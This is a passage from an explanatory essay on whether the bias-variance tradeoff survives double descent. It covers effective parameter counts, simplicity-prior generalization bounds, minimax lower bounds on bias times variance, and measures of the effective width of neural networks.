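Measurements of falling variance in wide networks refute what Geman and colleagues wrote about hidden units, but a bias-variance tradeoff could still exist under another measure of complexity. The number of hidden units may be a poor measure of how flexible a trained network is. If widening a network beyond some point makes it less flexible, more flexible models might still have less bias and more variance.

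Considerable evidence supports this. The same network can have much more variance with random labels than with true ones, overfitting depends on the training method, and Bartlett's bound depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. In the linear model with 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution with 1,000 weights had as little variance as a model with 10, so the number of weights seems a poor measure of its flexibility.

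But this defence needs another measure of flexibility to put in place of width.

### Textbooks since 2019

*An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James, Witten and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known textbook to take this position. As Neal noted, the first edition taught as a general rule that "as we use more flexible methods, the variance will increase". The second edition keeps its section on the tradeoff and adds one on double descent. Trevor Hastie, one of the book's four authors, also worked on the 2019 analysis of minimum-norm solutions.

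James and colleagues fit natural splines, smooth curves built from d adjustable components, to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. With d = 20, the curve passes through every point and test error is very high. With more components, many curves fit the points exactly, and test error falls again if we choose the minimum-norm one. They conclude that this doesn't contradict the tradeoff, because d does not measure the flexibility of curves that fit the data exactly. A minimum-norm spline with 42 components has less variance than the spline with 20.

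That is true, but the lower variance is also the evidence that the larger spline is less flexible. Predicting whether 42 components would give more variance than 20 would require another measure of flexibility.

In 2019 Neal said textbooks should not present the tradeoff as universal and should warn that upper bounds on test error can be too loose to show how the error itself changes with the number of parameters. The new edition of *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* considers the same evidence about large models, but it keeps the general rule and changes the meaning of "flexible".

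Other teaching material treats the question as less settled. A deep learning book published by Manning describes the balance between underfitting and overfitting as the classical view, then presents "a modern view on generalization" that includes double descent.

*Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* (van Erven, 2026), from a university course, also teaches the tradeoff and double descent together. It stresses that the VC dimension equals the number of parameters for only some classes of model. One of its theorems shows that, for linear regression with a fixed limit on the total magnitude of the weights, the number of examples sufficient to guarantee a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. At 95% confidence, going from a thousand weights to a million raises that number by about 60%.

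### Two ways to add parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent outside neural networks. In all three, the method of adding parameters changed at exactly the point where test error began to fall a second time.

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average target in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. A tree can't usefully grow once all the examples in each leaf have the same target, so they then added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees.

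Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error fell as the trees got more leaves, then rose or levelled off. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. The double descent curve came from first adding leaves and then switching to adding trees. By switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it. They found the same in boosting, where Belkin and colleagues had first added rounds and then averaged several boosted models.

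Linear regression is harder to explain this way because only the number of features seems to change. Curth and colleagues proved that, with more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

1. Without looking at the labels, combine the original features into as many new ones as there are examples.
2. Fit ordinary least squares to the new features.

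With 10,000 digits, the procedure therefore never fits more than 10,000 weights, and any further features only improve the combinations. Test error fell when the researchers added original features while keeping the number of combinations fixed, but followed a U-shaped curve when they used more combinations with a fixed number of surplus features. They could move the peak to other model sizes, or produce several peaks by alternating between these two ways of enlarging the model. The second fall also appeared in models that never fitted their training data exactly, so it does not depend on reaching the interpolation threshold.

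This argument is convincing for trees, since growing a tree and averaging many trees are plainly different. It is less convincing for linear regression, where someone who keeps adding features and always takes the minimum-norm solution changes only one setting and still gets a peak followed by a fall. Much the same is true of someone who widens a network.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues also wanted a measure that would work without a separate analysis of each method. All three methods predict with a weighted sum of the training targets, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)yᵢ. For m training examples, they define the effective number of parameters as

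p = m × (average of Σᵢ wᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs)

In the k-nearest-neighbour method, each of the k neighbours has weight 1/k, so p = m/k. For ordinary least squares, p at the training inputs is the number of coefficients. Statisticians had long calculated p at the training inputs, but calculating it at test inputs as well was new.

If the weights wᵢ don't depend on the labels, the variance due to label noise is σ²p/m. We can therefore work out p for the linear models with 100 examples from the variances that Hastie and colleagues' formula gives:

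| Actual weights | p at the training inputs | p at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Once the model fits exactly, p stays at 100 at the training inputs, because each prediction equals its training label, but it falls steeply at new inputs. In the experiments of Curth and colleagues, p at the test inputs also stopped rising when they switched to a different way of adding parameters. When they plotted test error against p instead of the actual number of parameters, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

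However, p alone doesn't determine the error. In the table, the models with 50 and 200 weights both have a p of 100. If the sum of the squared true weights is 5σ², their errors are σ² and 3.5σ², because only the larger model has bias. In the experiments too, adding trees or surplus features reduced p and also lowered the whole U-shaped curve.

A more basic difficulty is that variance must rise with p, whatever the data, because p is the label-noise variance multiplied by m/σ². Only the U shape of the test error could have turned out differently.

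The formula also leaves out some of the variance of a decision tree. The way the tree divides the inputs depends partly on the labels, so the weights wᵢ change when the labels do.

The same problem arises for neural networks that learn their features. The count does apply to lazy networks whose output is about zero before training, because the kernel formula makes each prediction a weighted sum of the training targets. Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks from their study. They suggested that wide networks might also combine two ways of adding complexity, but left this for future research.

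The answer depends on the measure of complexity. In 2020 Maddox, Benton and Wilson measured the complexity of neural networks by counting the directions in weight space that the training data determine. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression this count doesn't fall once there are more weights than examples, so it can't explain the second descent there. They also cite Buschjäger and Morik, who found that Rademacher complexity is no lower for a forest than for a single tree, although forests usually predict better.

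### A preference for simple functions

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the 2020 study, defends established theory in another way in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that double descent and the success of overparameterized networks are consistent with decades-old theories of generalization. In his view, a model can be extremely flexible as long as it has a soft preference for simple functions that fit the data.

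One of these theories extends the bound for a finite list of classifiers. Before seeing the data, we give every classifier h a positive share P(h), and the shares add up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

If K classifiers have equal shares, this is essentially the earlier bound. But we can give larger shares to simpler classifiers, for example 2⁻ᵇ to one that a fixed code can describe in b bits. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.08 for a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe, however many other classifiers the network can represent. For a classifier that takes a million bits, the term is about 2.6, which makes the bound useless.

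Widening a network therefore doesn't have to weaken the guarantee, as long as training still finds functions with short descriptions. This is a good answer to the charge that wide networks contradict learning theory. It is weaker support for the tradeoff, because we can't infer from an upper bound on error whether variance rises with b. Wilson also recommends flexible models over restricted ones, which is the reverse of the traditional advice.

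### When very low bias forces high variance

Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, avoid the problem of measuring complexity by asking how low any method can make bias and variance at the same time. They quote the 1992 paper's statement that the dilemma's limits "apply to all nonparametric inference methods, including neural networks".

Suppose the true function is either zero everywhere or has one small bump at x. With noisy data, the two cases look almost alike. A method with little bias must have an average prediction at x near zero in the first case and near the bump's height in the second. It can do this only if small differences in the data change its prediction a lot, so it must have high variance.

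To make this exact, let p and q now be the probability densities of the data in the two cases, and let m be the average prediction f under p. The average of f under q is then m plus the average, under p, of (f − m)(q/p − 1). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(difference between the two averages)² ≤ (variance of f under p) × D

where D is the average of (q/p − 1)² under p and measures how easily the data distinguish the two cases.

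Now take n noisy measurements, evenly spaced, of a function whose slope has a fixed limit. Let B be the largest possible gap between the average prediction at x and the truth, so that B² is the worst-case bias. If the bump has height 4B, the two average predictions differ by at least 2B. The slope limit allows a bump about as wide as it is high, so it covers a number of measurements proportional to nB. Each of them contributes about B² to D, which makes D proportional to nB³ when that number is small. The variance is therefore at least a constant times B²/(nB³), and

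B × variance ≥ constant/n

Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove a version of this for the worst-case variance of every method with B below 1. For smoother functions, a smaller power of B replaces B. If the constant is 1 and n is 10,000, the inequality gives:

| B | Worst-case bias, B² | Lowest possible worst-case variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.037 | 0.0014 | 0.0027 | 0.0041 |
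| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The U shape returns, and widening a network cannot remove it. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove similar results for the error averaged over all inputs and for finding the edge of a region from scattered points.

Most of these results are about the worst case, and bias and variance can both be small for a particular truth. For example, the James-Stein estimator shrinks noisy measurements of many numbers towards zero. For 100 numbers with a noise variance of 1, the raw measurements have an average total squared error of 100. The James-Stein average is never above 100, and is at most 2 if all the true numbers are zero. But Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber also prove a stronger theorem, that if a method's worst-case bias at a point shrinks as fast as the best possible total error, its variance is high for every function that isn't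 close to the limits of the class.

The tradeoff also has exceptions. A model with few parameters and plenty of data, such as least squares with the right features, can often have no bias and a finite variance. The best methods for estimating a long list of unknown numbers, most of which are zero, can have much less variance than bias. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* finds that even in this second setting, forcing the bias low enough makes the variance very large. A follow-up paper, *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023), describes the same setting as one where the tradeoff "does not always hold".

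None of this conflicts with the measurements in wide networks, because the number of hidden units does not appear in the inequality. Suppose widening a network reduces B from 0.2 to 0.1 and the variance from 0.05 to 0.02. Their product falls from 0.01 to 0.002, which is still far above the limit of 0.0001. B and the variance can both keep falling until the network is about as good as any method could be. The proofs also assume noisy measurements, while most labels in MNIST are correct.

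The bounds therefore support a limited version of the 1992 remark that low bias requires high variance. For many problems with noisy data, extremely low bias does require it. But the bounds don't establish whether a network with 1,000 hidden units has more variance than one with 100.

### Effective width

Two papers from 2026 measure width without counting every hidden unit separately. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) count units as one if their incoming weights, including the threshold, point in the same direction. If one rectified linear unit has incoming weights of 1 and 2 and another has 3 and 6, the second always outputs three times as much as the first, so a single unit could replace both.

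One proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and a little random noise in every step. As the width goes to infinity and the noise then goes to zero, the incoming weights collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can label the training inputs with two classes. Ten points on a line allow 20 such labelings, so the effective width is at most 39 even with infinitely many hidden units. In an example from the same work, the weights of 1,000 hidden units collapsed onto a small number of directions.

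This strongly supports the view that the number of hidden units can greatly overstate the complexity of what a network has learned. But the limit is rarely small. For 100 inputs of ten numbers each, it is typically in the tens of trillions. The theorem also doesn't establish how variance changes with effective width. In the theory it builds on, though, an infinitely wide network at any fixed level of noise ends up with the same function whatever its random starting weights, so one part of its variance, the optimization variance, is zero.

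*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) defines effective width as the smallest number of basis functions that can reproduce every hidden unit's output to within a given tolerance. A thousand units with nearly identical outputs have an effective width of 1.

For a hidden layer that stays fixed while the output weights are trained, they bound the gap between true and training error. Let R be the effective width, m the number of examples and A the sum of the magnitudes of the output weights. Apart from constants and some smaller terms, the gap is at most

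A√(R/m)

If A is 1 and m is 10,000, this is 0.1 for an effective width of 100 and 0.2 for 400. A larger effective width therefore weakens the guarantee, much as the traditional view would suggest, but only up to a limit that depends on the number of inputs.

The size of the output weights can reverse this. Singh and colleagues studied the task of telling whether a few chosen inputs contain an even or odd number of ones. If R is much smaller than m, fitting the examples exactly without using the rule requires enormous output weights, which make the guarantee useless but also make memorization difficult. Once R is about as large as m, the network may be able to memorize the examples with small weights, and only a penalty or the training method's tendency toward small weights can limit A.

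A larger effective width also helps in this task. A few hidden units are enough to represent the rule, but finding the relevant inputs requires more variety among the units. With three relevant inputs out of 100, R × m must be roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so a smaller effective width requires more examples. Like the older bounds, the formula for the gap gives only an upper limit.

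### What a useful measure would predict

Neal knew of the search for better measures when he wrote his thesis. He explains that he didn't look for "a more appealing measure of model complexity" because Geman and colleagues had made their claim about the number of hidden units. People also choose that number when they build a network, whereas they can't directly set p or the number of directions onto which the weights will collapse.

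He adds that belief in a universal tradeoff leads researchers to make wrong predictions about which model to choose. In his experience, most researchers who had not seen the earlier results on wide networks were incredulous when they heard that variance could fall with width. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that researchers had understood the tradeoff as a claim about network size, since the results should not have surprised them if they had meant some other measure.

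If we choose the measure after seeing the results, we can also protect the tradeoff from any evidence against it. Whenever variance falls, we can say that the model must have become less flexible. In the extreme case, we could define flexibility as variance, and then no experiment could contradict the claim.

A measure of complexity is informative only if it is fixed in advance and predicts something its definition doesn't already guarantee. Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity partly meets this standard, since it predicts where test error will peak. But it doesn't predict that variance will keep rising with complexity.

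Curth and colleagues tried something similar with boosting. They compared models that all had zero training error, so they couldn't use training error to choose among them. Instead they calculated the effective number of parameters at the test inputs, which doesn't require the test labels. This helped them pick a model that did well on new data, though they call this evidence anecdotal too.

The equivalent test for neural networks would be to calculate such a number for one trained network at each width, use it to predict where variance peaks, and only then train dozens of networks at each width to measure the variance.
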